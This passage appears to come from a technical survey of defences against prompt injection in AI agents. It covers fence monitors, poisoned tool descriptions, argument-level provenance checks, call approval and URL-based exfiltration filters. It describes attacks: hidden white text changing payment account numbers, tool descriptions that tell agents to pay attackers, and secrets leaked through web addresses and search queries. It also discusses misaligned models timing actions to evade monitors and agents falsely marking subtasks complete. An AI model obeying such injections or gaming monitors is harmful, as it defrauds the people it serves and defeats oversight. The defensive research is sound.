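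The danger begins when the model reads untrusted text, and by then the agent may already hold sensitive information. An engineer used to protecting such information might well overlook this and choose the middle version, because it puts safeguards in place before retrieving the secret.

### The fence theorem

The fence theorem generalises the summariser. It holds for every plan, and says that an agent with a fence is relatively secure under these conditions:

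- At the first read of outside content, the fence withdraws every tool that an injected instruction could call.
- No later trusted input, such as a new message from the user, gives any of those tools back.
- Each injection is a single tool call, not a small program.
- The model obeys injections on a schedule fixed in advance. What it puts into a call may depend on the user's secrets, but when it obeys may not.
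- The attacker sees the content and order of the calls that reach it, but not their timing, and not the calls that the monitor refuses. The comparison covers only runs in which equally many calls reach the attacker between one read and the next.
- The run comes to an end. For runs that may go on for ever, the theorem also requires that the model cannot go on obeying for ever.

The monitor refuses every injected call, and a refused call changes nothing the attacker can see, so the reference agent can wait during that step. Every other step is the same for both agents. This proof also holds under the stricter, uniform definition.

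Dongol also lists seven assumptions about the software around the agent:

- Trusted software runs the plan, so the model can't skip or alter its steps.
- The model reaches tools and outside sources only through the monitor.
- Outside content enters the model's context only after the monitor has allowed the read.
- Refusals have no effect that the attacker can see.
- The attacker can't see the agent's internal steps. Even showing the user a reply breaks this assumption if the reply loads an image from the attacker's site.
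- A fresh session wipes everything the model retained from outside content.
- The attacker can't write to any source that the system trusts. A calendar that accepts invitations from strangers therefore doesn't qualify.

The single-call condition matters because an injected program might do damage without making any calls. It could overwrite a value that the plan sends later, and the fence would not help because the plan itself makes the call that leaks the secret. A second theorem covers injected programs if they run in a sandbox that discards their changes and the fence blocks both their reads and their calls.

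The ban on giving tools back is awkward for an assistant that handles one email after another. If the monitor restores the tools while the model still has an old email in its context, the leak returns. Dongol proposes restoring them only at the start of a fresh session. Long-term memory undermines this, because an instruction saved there can come back in every later conversation, as happened in one reported attack on ChatGPT. Loading the memory would have to count as another read of outside content.

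To see how other defences fare, Dongol judged 25 small agents that each isolate one mechanism. Ten are secure, nine leak, and the verdict on the other six depends on a further condition, such as whether the attacker can see refusals. Eight of the ten secure verdicts cover only the attack in the example, although the general theorems extend two of those eight. One of the six conditional cases is a popular defence that marks outside text and asks the model not to obey it. It leaks under every possible marking unless one assumes that the model respects the marking, which is what is in doubt. Approving one exact call is safer than approving a tool in general, which also leaks.

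Claude Code helped write the proofs. Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verified all of this, in about 31,600 lines, so the theorems follow from the definitions. Somebody still has to check by other means whether a particular firm's software fits those definitions.

### What the theorem leaves to trust

The theorem covers only leaks. Dongol excludes cases in which an injection makes an agent act without revealing anything, and a payment to the wrong account may be such a case. The firm also could not withdraw its payment tool, because the plan requires the agent to pay after reading the invoice. It could withdraw the email tool, the web browser and the power to edit the supplier list, which would be well worth doing. But the payment tool would stay available, and an injected payment would break the theorem's first condition.

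Relative security also does not measure whether the agent gets work done. A monitor that refuses every call passes the test, because the reference agent cannot act either.

Relative security permits whatever the plan discloses, so the plan serves as the security policy. If the planner mistakenly adds a step that emails the whole supplier list to Harlow Print, the reference agent sends the list too, and the test detects no violation. Dongol leaves the planner's correctness out of scope. This is reasonable for a theory of prompt injection, because the planner has read nothing hostile. But assuming the planner is correct is a poor assumption for a misaligned model, which could write a harmful plan from an honest request.

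The same problem affects the steps that the model carries out. Dongol's theorem assumes that the model departs from the plan only by following instructions in something it has read. Under that assumption, the agent can safely hold all its tools until it first reads outside content. But a misaligned model needs no such instructions and could misuse the tools before they are restricted. An operator can prevent this by letting the model return only text and having ordinary software make the tool calls. However, the theorem treats the model's proper work, such as writing a summary, as part of the plan, so it offers no protection against a summary that the model has deliberately made misleading.

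The condition about a fixed schedule excludes a model that decides when to obey based on a secret or the monitor's responses. Dongol leaves this case for future work. The condition is acceptable for a crude injection that takes effect as soon as the agent reads it, but a misaligned model may not satisfy it, because such a model can choose when to act and react to refusals. The proof therefore gives no assurance about a misaligned model, though the fence may still stop one, since a withdrawn tool stays withdrawn regardless of why the agent tries to use it.

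Finally, the theorem requires a plan made in advance, so it does not apply to the ordinary agent loop, in which the model picks every call as it goes. Without a plan, a reference agent has nothing to run, so there is nothing to compare the real agent with.

### Tasks that a fixed plan cannot do

Some tasks can't be planned from the request alone. An agent buying something may find that it must first log in to the shop with a code sent by email. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of the 97 tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark require the agent to change its plan. A defence that holds the agent to its first plan therefore appears to have little effect on how many of the benchmark's tasks it can complete.

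They wrote 60 new tasks that each require replanning and include a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a request to log in. The table gives their results for GPT-4o. The task counts come from runs without an attack.

| Defence | How it limits the agent | Tasks completed, of 60 | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | 32 | 37.8% |
| DRIFT | An initial plan, plus a second check that can allow departures | 18 | 0.8% |
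| Tool Filter | Only the tools that seem relevant at the start | 5 | 4.2% |
| CaMeL | A fixed program written from the user's request | 0 | 0% |

The absence of successful attacks on CaMeL means little, because an agent that completes no tasks is hard to exploit. Its failure to complete any tasks is also a worst case, since Li and colleagues chose only tasks that a fixed plan can't handle. They also told the agents not to ask the user for confirmation, which ruled out the obvious remedy of having the user approve a change of plan. The loss of usefulness depends on the work. A firm whose assistant pays ordinary invoices might lose very little, but an assistant that books travel would struggle as soon as a hotel was full.

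Letting an agent revise its plan can also make it less reliable. *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026) compared planning methods on 158 hard web tasks, with no attacker involved. Fixed plans gave more consistent results than a single agent that revised its plan as it went. The revising agents often repeated the same actions, lost track of their progress or marked unfinished subtasks as complete. So a firm may have reasons besides security to prefer a fixed plan, provided that the task suits one.

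### Poisoned tool descriptions

A planner that has read no email may still have read text written by an outsider, because it chooses tools by reading a short description of each one. Many agents get their tools from outside suppliers, often through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Whoever runs the tool server writes the descriptions.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Twice Before You Act*, tested what happens when some tool descriptions are hostile. They used the 97 AgentDojo tasks and altered the descriptions of about 40% of the tools in each of its four settings, which include banking and travel, choosing tools that the agent rarely used. Each altered description contained an instruction to take some other action first, such as sending money to the attacker with the normal payment tool. An agent could therefore cause harm without calling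 any tool with an altered description. A check that looked only for malicious tools would not flag the payment, because the payment tool is legitimate and working normally.

With GPT-4o and no defence, the attack succeeded in 42 of the 97 tasks. Susceptibility ranged from 4% for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 53% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. More capable models were not reliably safer, perhaps because they understood and followed the false instructions better. Existing defences against prompt injection helped only partly. Hiding tools that seemed irrelevant to the task reduced the attack's success rate from 42% to 10%, but also reduced the share of tasks completed from 78% to 69%.

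Their own defence, Tool-Guard, uses what they call isolated planning:

1. The software keeps two lists of tools. At the start, every tool is on the same list.
2. The planner proposes a next call from each list separately, without the descriptions on the other list, and the software picks one of the proposals.
3. A model checks whether the chosen tool suits the task, and whether its arguments come from the user's request or from earlier results.
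4. If the call fails either check, the software moves that tool to the other list and the planner tries again.

If a hostile description has pushed the agent towards the payment tool, the tool and that description end up on different lists. The agent can still use the tool, but the planner now considers it without the hostile text.

With Tool-Guard, successful attacks on GPT-4o fell from 42 to 2. Without an attack, the agent completed 70 tasks instead of 74. This small loss may be due to chance, since results varied by several percentage points when Shi and colleagues repeated the test with Tool-Guard five times. Running time rose to about 3.7 times the original.

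Isolated planning contributed less to security than its name suggests. When Shi and colleagues kept the checks but removed the separate lists, the attack still succeeded only twice, but the agent completed just 54 tasks. So the checks stop the attacks, and the separate lists let the agent keep working afterwards. A language model makes these checks, and it approves a call unless something looks clearly wrong. The separation may also be weaker in practice than described, because the paper's planning prompt shows the model both lists together and tells it to choose from one.

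Dongol suggests the stricter approach of treating the descriptions themselves as outside content. A fence would then close at the start of the session, leaving only the tools that the user's task needs. This stops the poisoned calls in Dongol's examples, but it assumes that trusted software is already running a plan that the descriptions did not influence. In the attacks that prompted the examples, the model reads the descriptions before making its own plan. The fence would block the resulting call, so the user's own email would not be sent.

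An accurate description doesn't establish that a tool is safe either. In *Trust No Tool*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) built 1,970 test cases around tools that behave normally while an agent tries them out and cause harm only when the final call meets a hidden condition. Their best defence scored the risk of the final call using that call and a record of three trial calls. It missed 4.2% of harmful calls and raised false alarms on 5.0% of safe ones. On cases unlike its training data, a combined score that penalises both kinds of error fell from 84 to 57 out of 100. A few successful trial payments are therefore weak evidence that a new payment tool is safe, and a firm adding one would do better to find out who runs it.

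### Learning which sequences are normal

A defender can record what an agent normally does and stop it when it does something else, instead of fixing a plan for each task. *Agent-Sentry* takes this approach. For example, an email assistant that forwards a message and then deletes it may be hiding evidence of a theft. If that pair of calls never appears in the records of legitimate work, the defender can stop the agent without a specific rule against it.

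The defence checks each proposed action in up to three stages. First, a classifier examines the order of the calls so far and where each argument came from, without reading the outside text. It then allows the action, blocks it or marks it as ambiguous. If the action is ambiguous, the software looks up values such as recipients and account numbers in a list from earlier legitimate runs, and allows the action if they come from trusted sources. If that doesn't settle the matter, a second language model decides by comparing the action with the user's request.

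The main figures for the AgentDojo and AgentDyn tasks are impressive: the defence allowed 95.1% of harmless runs and blocked 94.3% of successful attacks. But the researchers had fitted the rules to the same runs that they used for the test. They argue that this makes for a fair comparison with rival defences, whose policies also cover the whole test environment. A firm has to deal with invoices that nobody has seen yet, so the other results are a better guide:

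| How the researchers fitted the defence | Harmless runs allowed | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written detectors, tested on unseen runs of the same tasks | 87.1% | 93.2% |
| Machine-learned classifier, tested on unseen runs of the same tasks | 69.1% | 91.2% |
| Hand-written detectors, fitted on a different set of tasks | 79.1% | 95.0% |
| Machine-learned classifier, fitted on a different set of tasks | 64.4% | 90.9% |

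Between about an eighth and a third of legitimate runs are therefore blocked. The learned classifier had too little data, only 126 harmless runs across seven agents. On a much larger benchmark that the researchers built, it allowed 96.4% of harmless runs and blocked 96.8% of attacks. In that benchmark, users usually state at least one important detail in the request. The AgentDojo and AgentDyn tasks leave such details to a file or a web page, as the office manager did with "pay the invoice in this email". An account number from a stranger's document then looks much like an injected one.

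*Agent-Sentry* also relies on the agent to report where each argument came from. The software checks some of these reports, for instance by looking for the value in the source the agent named, but the researchers accept that this only reduces the dependence on honest reports. The version with hand-written detectors also allows an action when none of its combined rules applies, so an unfamiliar combination of warning signs can pass without further review.

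A record of normal behaviour helps even less against a misaligned model, which could do harm through calls that the firm makes every day. For example, an accounts assistant routinely reads an invoice and then pays it. The researchers exclude requests such as "pay the bill" when there are several bills, and they acknowledge that their second model won't reliably catch a forged invoice that looks genuine apart from the account number.

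## Filling in recipients, amounts and other details

An accounts assistant makes payments every day, so a monitor that checks only which tools it uses won't flag a payment to a thief. An attacker can do the most harm by changing the details of a call that everyone expects. If the white text in the PDF gets the assistant to replace account ...7733 with another one, the tool, the payee's name and the amount are all correct, but the firm loses £1,840 and still owes Harlow Print the same sum. The amount can also go wrong without an attacker, as when an assistant misses a decimal point and pays the right supplier £184,000.

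*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) compares injections that make an agent call an extra tool with injections that keep the expected tool but change an argument. Hiding irrelevant tools from the agent worked fairly well against extra calls but noticeably less well against changed arguments. The paper's own defence also checks argument values. Switching off those checks in a separate test raised the share of attacks that succeeded from 5.1% to 24.0%.

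### The confused deputy

The problem is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that turns source code into runnable software, had permission to write to any file in a system directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

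Hardy considers the obvious fixes and finds fault with each. The compiler could refuse every file name in the system directory, but some users have a legitimate reason to write there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but then someone would have to change the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. The underlying problem was that the compiler had some authority from the company and some from the user, and had no way to specify which to use for a particular file. A program is now called a confused deputy if someone who lacks its authority can get it to use that authority for them.

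Similarly, the invoice assistant gets its authority to pay from the firm, but the account number may come from whoever wrote the PDF. Both reach the bank in one tool call, and nothing in the call shows who chose which value.

Hardy's solution was the capability, a single object that identifies a file and gives permission to write to it. Users would give the compiler a capability for their own output file, but they couldn't give it one for the billing file because they didn't have one. The equivalent for the invoice would be permission to pay one account. This would stop the theft, but the manager would have to choose the account before the assistant started work, and "pay the invoice in this email" leaves that choice to the assistant.

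### What agent frameworks check

Most developers build agents with a framework, a ready-made kit that runs the loop and passes on tool calls. Mellafe Zuvic audited the public source code of LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit to see whether any of these frameworks, by default, checks the actual values in a call against a policy and refuses the call if they fail.

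LangChain, LlamaIndex and Stripe's kit all have what Mellafe Zuvic calls capability gates, which limit which tools the agent can call but not which values it can put in them. (Hardy uses "capability" more strictly.) LangChain looks up the tool by name, usually checks that the arguments have the right form, and runs it. Checking the form wouldn't catch a thief's account number, because it has the same form as a supplier's. LlamaIndex confirms that the tool exists and passes the arguments on. Stripe's kit, the most directly tied to payments, limits the permitted actions and what the access key can do, but within those limits it forwards the amount and customer that the model supplies. Stripe's own servers may check more, but their code isn't public.

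Without a check on values, a framework will run any well-formed call that the model proposes. Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated this with a fixed call that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. LangChain ran the call against a simulated payment service, and a companion test with LlamaIndex had the same result. An audit of source code can't show how often such frameworks run hostile calls in practice.

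Models vary widely in how often they propose such calls. In a related test of 27 models, the 12 cheaper ones attempted the unauthorised action 60% of the time on average, compared with 19% for the 15 flagship models. In a replica of a payment assistant, two of the cheaper models, GPT-4o mini and GLM-4.5-Air, attempted an unauthorised payout in all ten trials when the injected text resembled a routine message from the finance department.

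Mellafe Zuvic then put an authorisation step called ScopeGate between the model and the tools. It allows a call only if the call passes each of these checks:

1. The tool is on the operator's list.
2. Protected values, such as the account, are on the operator's list for that tool.
3. Any amount is an ordinary number between zero and a ceiling.
4. If the tool has side effects, the call carries a key that prevents accidental repeats, where the policy requires one.

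An error during the checks also counts as a refusal, but this precaution isn't enough by itself. An early version accepted an amount with the special value "not a number" because it compared the amount with the ceiling carelessly.

ScopeGate blocked the redirected payout. It also refused 48 hand-made attempts to bypass it and all 29 unauthorised calls from a model that could read the reasons for each refusal and try again. These refusals are not surprising, since the approved list in the payout test contained only one account. ScopeGate raised no false alarms in ten harmless trials, but that is far too few to show how often it would block legitimate actions.

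A merchant's payout account is also the easy case, because the merchant has only one and knows what it is. An assistant that pays suppliers needs a long list of accounts, and both Harlows are on it, so checking the list would not catch a payment to the wrong one.

### Judging each argument separately

Some arguments in an agent's tool calls should come from external content. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to the boss. The page should determine the body of the email, but not the recipient.

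They prove that a monitor can't get this right if it makes one decision for the whole call. Such a monitor gives each tool either a strict label, which blocks any call with an argument from an untrusted source, or a lax label, which allows such calls. An email to the boss and an email to the attacker might both contain text from the page. The strict label blocks both emails and the lax label allows both, so the monitor must be wrong about one of them.

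Their alternative gives each argument a role and sets the level of trust that role requires. A recipient must come from the user or a source the system trusts, while an email body can come from anywhere. When the agent combines two values, the result gets the lower of their trust levels, so passing an attacker's address through several tools can't raise its trust level.

On AgentDojo, this defence blocked every attack on the three strongest models tested, though only one to three of the 27 attacks had succeeded on those models without any defence. The agents completed 38% to 46% of ordinary tasks with the defence, down from 46% to 60% without it. This was still 8 to 16 percentage points better than with CaMeL. Mistaken labels probably caused some of the drop. When software labelled 20 real tools, it got 87% of the roles and 77% of the sources right.

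### Trusted values that nobody authorised

Even with correct labels, an agent can fill in the wrong value. Ameur and colleagues describe a user who says, "Send the Q3 summary to my manager." The agent looks in the company directory and picks the legal team's address. There is no injection and the directory is a trusted source, so a provenance check approves the email. The manager's address would have come from the same directory, so checking the source cannot distinguish the right address from the wrong one. Outdated directories, old email threads and documents planted by an insider can all supply such values, which Ameur and colleagues call trusted but unauthorised.

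Their defence, IntentFlow, also compares each value with what the user asked for. It works like this:

1. Each argument has a role. An argument is authority-bearing if changing it could change who or what the call reaches, or with what authority it runs. An email's recipient and attachment are in this group. Its subject and body are content.
2. A language model turns the user's request into an intent contract, a list of the action and the people, files or addresses that the user authorised. A directory written by hand translates phrases such as "my manager" into an address.
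3. The software traces each value in the proposed call to its source and labels it as coming from the user, an internal document, an injected document, a mixture or an unknown source. A list of recipients gets the label of its least trusted member.
4. The software gives each argument one of four verdicts: block, ask the user, rewrite or allow. The strictest verdict applies to the whole call.

An argument *a* with value *v* is safe, given the intent contract *I* and the provenance policy *P*, only if

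IntentAuthorizes(*v*, *a*, *I*) and ProvenanceAllowed(*v*, role(*a*), *P*).

The legal team's address meets the second condition but not the first. Before the call runs, the software also confirms that the call is identical to the one it checked, so nothing can change the recipient in between.

Ameur and colleagues tested this on 200 attacks of various kinds and on another 50 in which the wrong value came from trusted material. They ran 50 harmless tasks alongside the second set.

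| Check | General attacks that ran, of 200 | Trusted but unauthorised values that ran, of 50 | Harmless tasks allowed, of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance only | 101 | 50 | 50 |
| Intent only | 74 | 2 | 50 |
| Simplified CaMeL check: the value must appear word for word in the request | 74 | 0 | 34 |
| Intent, provenance and roles | 48 | 11 | 50 |
| Full IntentFlow, with a registry of addresses, query checks and stricter defaults | 24 | 0 | 50 |

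The fourth row does worse than intent alone on trusted but unauthorised values. In 10 of its 11 failures, the software couldn't match database addresses to anything in the request, so it fell back on the provenance check, which passed them. Using provenance to fill gaps in the intent check therefore brings back the original problem.

The full version stopped all 134 general attacks that changed an authority-bearing argument. The 24 attacks that got through changed content, such as the subject of an email or the text of a file. An attacker could still have the assistant send the correct recipient, Harlow Print, a message with a fraudulent link. Ameur and colleagues exclude this danger from their claims, along with side channels, errors in extracting the user's intent, and attacks on the choice of tool or on the checking software itself.

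These results somewhat overstate the system's performance, because the researchers supplied the correct intent, the correct roles and, in the general test, a label for each injected document. When they repeated the 400 general tasks with a model extracting the intent, no decision changed, but they say the intents were too easy to extract for this to show that extraction is accurate. Roles may be a bigger problem. When software inferred them for 150 arguments of unfamiliar tools, it missed 26% of the authority-bearing arguments, and a missed argument does not get the strict check.

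The researchers also ran a live agent through 110 tasks that included an attack, still with correct intent and labels. The agent proposed a corrupted call in 17 of them, and IntentFlow stopped all 17. It allowed 48 of 50 harmless tasks. Each decision typically took 64 milliseconds, plus the time a model needs to extract the intent, so speed is unlikely to be an obstacle.

### The invoice under this rule

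Suppose the firm adopts IntentFlow for payments, links each supplier's name to an account in the directory, and marks the payee, account and amount as authority-bearing. The amount doesn't clearly fit the paper's definition, because changing it doesn't change where the money goes, but a firm would still want to protect it.

If the manager writes "pay Harlow Print £1,840", the intent contract contains the payee, the amount and, from the directory, account ...7733. A proposed payment with these details matches the contract and goes through. A payment to an account from the white text doesn't match, and neither does one to Harlow Printing Supplies. An approved list and a provenance check would both let the payment to Harlow Printing Supplies through, because its account comes from the firm's own list.

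But the manager wrote "pay the invoice in this email", so the contract contains an action with no payee, account or amount. The strict version of IntentFlow blocks the genuine payment because the account number appears only in a PDF from outside. Another version asks the manager. If someone has doctored the PDF, the manager gets the same question with a different account number, unless the software recognises the document as hostile and blocks the payment. A firm has no benchmark that identifies hostile documents, so the version that asks keeps the money safe only if the manager knows or looks up Harlow Print's account number.

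Pasting the invoice into the request would make matters worse, because the prototype counts any value in the request as authorised by the user, even if an injected document also contains it.

### Approving a tool or approving a call

When the software asks the manager for approval, the protection also depends on what the approval permits. Dongol compares two possibilities in two small examples. In both, an agent repeatedly reads an email, gets Alice's approval for a reply and sends it. The agent's memory also contains private data that it has no reason to send. An approval lets the agent use the sending tool even after it has read outside content, whereas a fence withdraws the tool at that point.

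In the first example, Tool Approval, Alice's "yes" permits the next use of the sending tool with any content. The attacker's email tells the agent to send the private data. If the model obeys after Alice has approved her reply but before the reply goes out, the monitor lets the private data through. It then blocks Alice's reply, because the injected message has used up the approval.

In the second, Call Approval, Alice's approval covers only the exact reply she saw. Let *s* be the private data and *v* the approved reply. The monitor now allows the injected message only if *s* = *v*. Whether or not they match, the attacker receives one message containing *v*, and so learns nothing about *s* from what arrives. Dongol proves that this holds for every injected instruction to send something, as long as the model doesn't keep obeying injections forever. All of Alice's approved replies also arrive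 eventually, so the protection doesn't stop the agent from doing its job.

An attacker who can time the messages also learns whether the private data is the same as the reply. If *s* = *v*, the injected call replaces the planned one and the reply arrives one step early. Otherwise the monitor blocks the injected call and the reply arrives on schedule.

How much this matters depends on the secret. Each approved reply tests one of a hundred million possibilities if the secret is an eight-digit account number. If it is a yes-or-no answer and Alice's reply is "yes", the timing of a single message reveals it. For most firms this would be a minor worry compared with Tool Approval, which can reveal the whole secret at once.

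Dongol's proofs concern information leaks, but the same distinction applies to payments. A button labelled "allow this assistant to make a payment" would authorise whichever payment came next. The manager could authorise only one particular payment if the button were labelled "pay £1,840 to Harlow Print, account ...7733", assuming they read the number before pressing the button.

### When users leave the details out

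A practical objection is that people seldom state every detail. The manager wrote "pay the invoice in this email" because they wanted the agent to find the account and the amount. A check that requires both in the request would leave the manager to look them up.

The experiments support this for strict designs. The simplified CaMeL check in the table blocked 16 of 50 harmless tasks because users had referred to a person or a database by a familiar name. *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reports results on AgentDyn, the benchmark of tasks that agents can't fully plan in advance. GPT-4o completed 53% of these tasks without a defence but only 7% under Progent, which applies fixed rules to each tool call. ToolFence normally lets a separate model add permissions that the initial policy overlooked. When Li and colleagues removed this feature, agents under attack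 completed 36% of their tasks, down from 44% and below the 40% they completed with no defence.

Asking the user recovers much of the lost work, as it did in Ameur and colleagues' test of database addresses. But they assumed that users always answer correctly, and a manager who has to confirm forty invoices a week may well stop reading them. A version of the rule that allowed unresolved addresses let through five of 30 attacks and completed no more legitimate requests than the strict version.

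Another answer is to authorise the source of a value instead of the value itself, as Wang and colleagues' defence, AuthGraph, does. If a user asks for a flight and a hotel, a planner that has seen only the request decides that the flight code must come from the flight search. The user doesn't need to know the code, and a code planted in a hotel listing fails the check. On AgentDojo, AuthGraph reduced the attack success rate against GPT-4o from 40% to 1%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell only from 79% to 76%. On AgentDyn, the agent still completed 51% of ordinary tasks. Without the source check, the attack success rate on AgentDojo rose to 18%, so the protection didn't come only from checking which tools the agent used.

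These figures show that protecting arguments need not block much ordinary work, but they don't cover the doctored invoice. Wang and colleagues exclude cases in which the user tells the agent to do what an email says, and cases in which the attacker has tampered with the authorised source. The invoice is arguably both. If the rule requires the account to come from the PDF, the white text in that PDF satisfies it. A rule that accepts any entry in the supplier list also can't distinguish between the two Harlows.

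A provenance check also can't help when the attacker has already deceived the user. In one of ToolFence's tests, the user's own request identified the attacker's account as a new landlord's. The full set of checks allowed five of the 285 unauthorised calls, and all five came from that task.

The objection is weaker if the firm can also authorise details outside the request. Harlow Print's account number rarely changes, so the firm can confirm it once and store it where the assistant can't edit it. The assistant can then use the PDF to identify the supplier but must take the account from the firm's records. The amount changes every month and has to come from the invoice, so the firm might compare it with the purchase order or set a ceiling. A limit of one payment per invoice, like the single-use permissions in ToolFence, would also stop the assistant from paying twice after an unclear error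 message from the bank.

With these rules, the assistant can follow "pay the invoice in this email" without asking the manager anything, as long as the firm already knows the supplier. A doctored PDF could still make the firm overpay a real supplier, up to the ceiling, but it couldn't make the firm pay a stranger. The assistant could also still choose the wrong Harlow. To prevent that, the manager would have to add the supplier's name, as in "pay the Harlow Print invoice in this email".

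## Search queries and web addresses

Before storing Harlow Print's account number, the firm might ask the assistant to look the company up online. The assistant runs a search, opens the company's website and reads a page. Each step sends somebody outside the firm a message that the assistant wrote, though most people would count the lookup among the safest things an agent can do, since it changes nothing and pays nobody.

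### What a request gives away

To fetch a page, a program sends the page's full address to the computer that hosts it. The address names a site and a page, and may end with extra values after a question mark. Websites commonly log every address that visitors request, so the owner can read those values later. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes how attackers can plant text that gets an agent to load an address on the attackers' site with private information attached. The user may not notice, because the agent can make the request in the background while loading an image or previewing a link.

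A search query goes to the company that runs the search engine and may include details that the user never typed. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may turn "What are some good restaurants near me?" into "top restaurants San Francisco", using a location estimated from the user's IP address. It may also draw on saved memories, such as that the user is vegan.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu* says that OpenAI sends business and university customers' queries to Microsoft's Bing without account, device or internet identifiers. Bing still receives the text of each query, which identifies the firm if it includes the firm's name. Queries can also reach unintended recipients. Ars Technica's *Oddest ChatGPT leaks yet* reported that some ChatGPT queries had appeared in a Google analytics tool. OpenAI confirmed that a glitch had affected how it routed a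 small number of searches and said it had fixed the problem.

### The trouble with "read-only"

Under the Model Context Protocol, a supplier can label a tool as read-only. The label means only that the tool doesn't modify its environment. A program that trusts the supplier may then call the tool without asking the user to confirm (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

Web search and page fetching both fit that definition. An assistant could therefore send the firm's bank balance to a stranger without confirmation, because the request changes nothing. The label helps prevent damage to stored data, but it does not prevent disclosure.

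A separate label indicates whether a tool deals with the outside world. Software could use it to block such tools once an agent has read private data, a rule the Model Context Protocol project gives as an example. However, the labels are only hints. Many suppliers omit them, a dishonest supplier can lie, and the project recommends network controls or a sandbox for anyone who needs a guarantee.

It is better to sort these tools by who receives the request. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, a guide to an optional setting that limits ChatGPT's contact with outside services, rates reading as lower risk only for apps the administrator trusts. For untrusted apps, it advises against both reading and writing. By this standard, looking up Harlow Print in the firm's own supplier list is a different kind of action from looking it up on the web, although both are "reads".

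### Checking whether an address is already public

OpenAI considers a list of trusted sites a useful defence but too weak on its own, partly because many legitimate sites have links that forward the visitor elsewhere. A check that covers only the first site can approve a request that ends up on an attacker's server. A strict list also produces needless warnings, because people use far more sites than any list contains, and users who see too many warnings learn to click through them.

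In January 2026, OpenAI described a check on the exact address instead:

1. A crawler, a program that explores the web as a search engine does, records the public addresses it finds. It has no access to users' conversations, accounts or personal data.
2. When an agent is about to load an address automatically, the software looks for that exact address in the crawler's records.
3. If the address is there, the agent loads it.
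4. If not, the software either tells the agent to try a different website or shows the user a warning. The warning displays the address and explains that it may include information from the conversation.

The reasoning is that an address which exists publicly, independently of any conversation, is unlikely to contain secrets from one.

Suppose the assistant tries to open `harlowprint.example/contact`. The crawler found this page through a link on the company's home page, so the address matches one the crawler found and the page loads. Harlow Print can tell from the request that someone wanted its contact details.

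Now suppose a dishonest employee at Harlow Print wants to know how much the firm can afford before the next price negotiation. The employee uses white text in the PDF to instruct the assistant to open `harlowprint.example/contact?balance=48210`, which ends with the firm's bank balance. The site and page are the same as before, so a list of trusted sites would allow the request. But nobody has published a link containing the firm's balance, so the crawler has no record of the full address. Either the assistant does without the page, or the manager sees a warning that shows the balance.

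The exact match also solves much of the forwarding problem. A trusted site can normally forward the balance to another server only if the first address contains it, and that address won't match.

The rule can flag legitimate links in the kind of work this assistant does. The "view invoice online" link in the supplier's email is probably unique to the customer, so the crawler won't have recorded it, and the manager gets a warning about a genuine invoice. The warning is hard to judge because the long code in such a link looks much like disguised data. OpenAI hasn't said in its posts on the check how often the check interrupts legitimate work or misses a leak.

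Google has adopted a similar rule for the agent in its Chrome browser. Parker writes in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (2025) that fixed software restricts the addresses the model generates to known, public ones.

According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, Claude can fetch only web addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, for instance in the user's message or in search results, and may not construct them itself. Anthropic changed this rule in July 2026, after an outside researcher found a flaw in it, so that Claude can no longer fetch links found only inside fetched pages, as Willison (2026) noted.

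If the manager pasted the online invoice's link into the request, Anthropic's rule would allow the assistant to open it even though no crawler had ever seen it. ChatGPT apparently does the same. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, by a researcher who reported leaks through web addresses to OpenAI in 2023, describes user-entered addresses as safe for that chat. This works for private links, but users have to be careful about what they paste. The two rules differ when the assistant comes up with an address itself, such as Harlow Print's contact page. Under OpenAI's check, the assistant can load the page if the crawler has recorded it, whereas under Anthropic's rule it can't until the user supplies the address or a search returns it. Anthropic acknowledges that some risk remains and, where leaks are a concern, suggests limiting the sites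 or the number of fetches, or turning the tool off.

### Safe Url and the harder case of searches

In March 2026, OpenAI described its protection in broader terms under the name Safe Url. The software is meant to detect when a request would send a third party information that the assistant learned in the conversation. It then either shows the user that information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and has the agent look for another way. OpenAI applies Safe Url to the pages and bookmarks that an agent opens in Atlas, OpenAI's browser, and to searches and page visits in Deep Research, a feature that gathers material for long reports.

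OpenAI refers readers to its January post for the details of Safe Url, so Safe Url evidently uses the public-address check for pages. That check doesn't work for searches, because agents normally write a new query for each task. A useful query also has to contain something from the conversation. For example, "Harlow Print bank details" includes a name that the assistant learned from a private email, but the search would be pointless without it. The software therefore has to determine which details may be sent out, and OpenAI hasn't explained how in either post.

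An agent can leak a lot through its searches even when no attacker is steering it. In *MosaicLeaks*, Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,001 research tasks, most of which mix questions about a company's internal documents with questions about the web. The answer to each question feeds into the next. They then gave only the agent's web queries to a second model, which tried to work out what the documents contained.

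In one example, an agent searches twice for how much online traffic a grocer called Lee's Market gained in 2020. It finds the answer, 15%, in an internal document and uses it in a search on another topic. No single query reveals the secret that the grocer's traffic grew by 15%, but someone who sees all three can infer it. A check that examined one query at a time would probably allow each of them.

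The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, in two ways. A run counts as a leak if the observer recovered at least part of one private fact.

| Version of the model | Tasks solved | Runs that leaked | Web queries per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.7% | 34.0% | 3.8 |
| Trained only to solve the tasks | 59.3% | 51.8% | 7.4 |
| Trained to solve the tasks and protect privacy | 58.1% | 6.5% | 5.1 |

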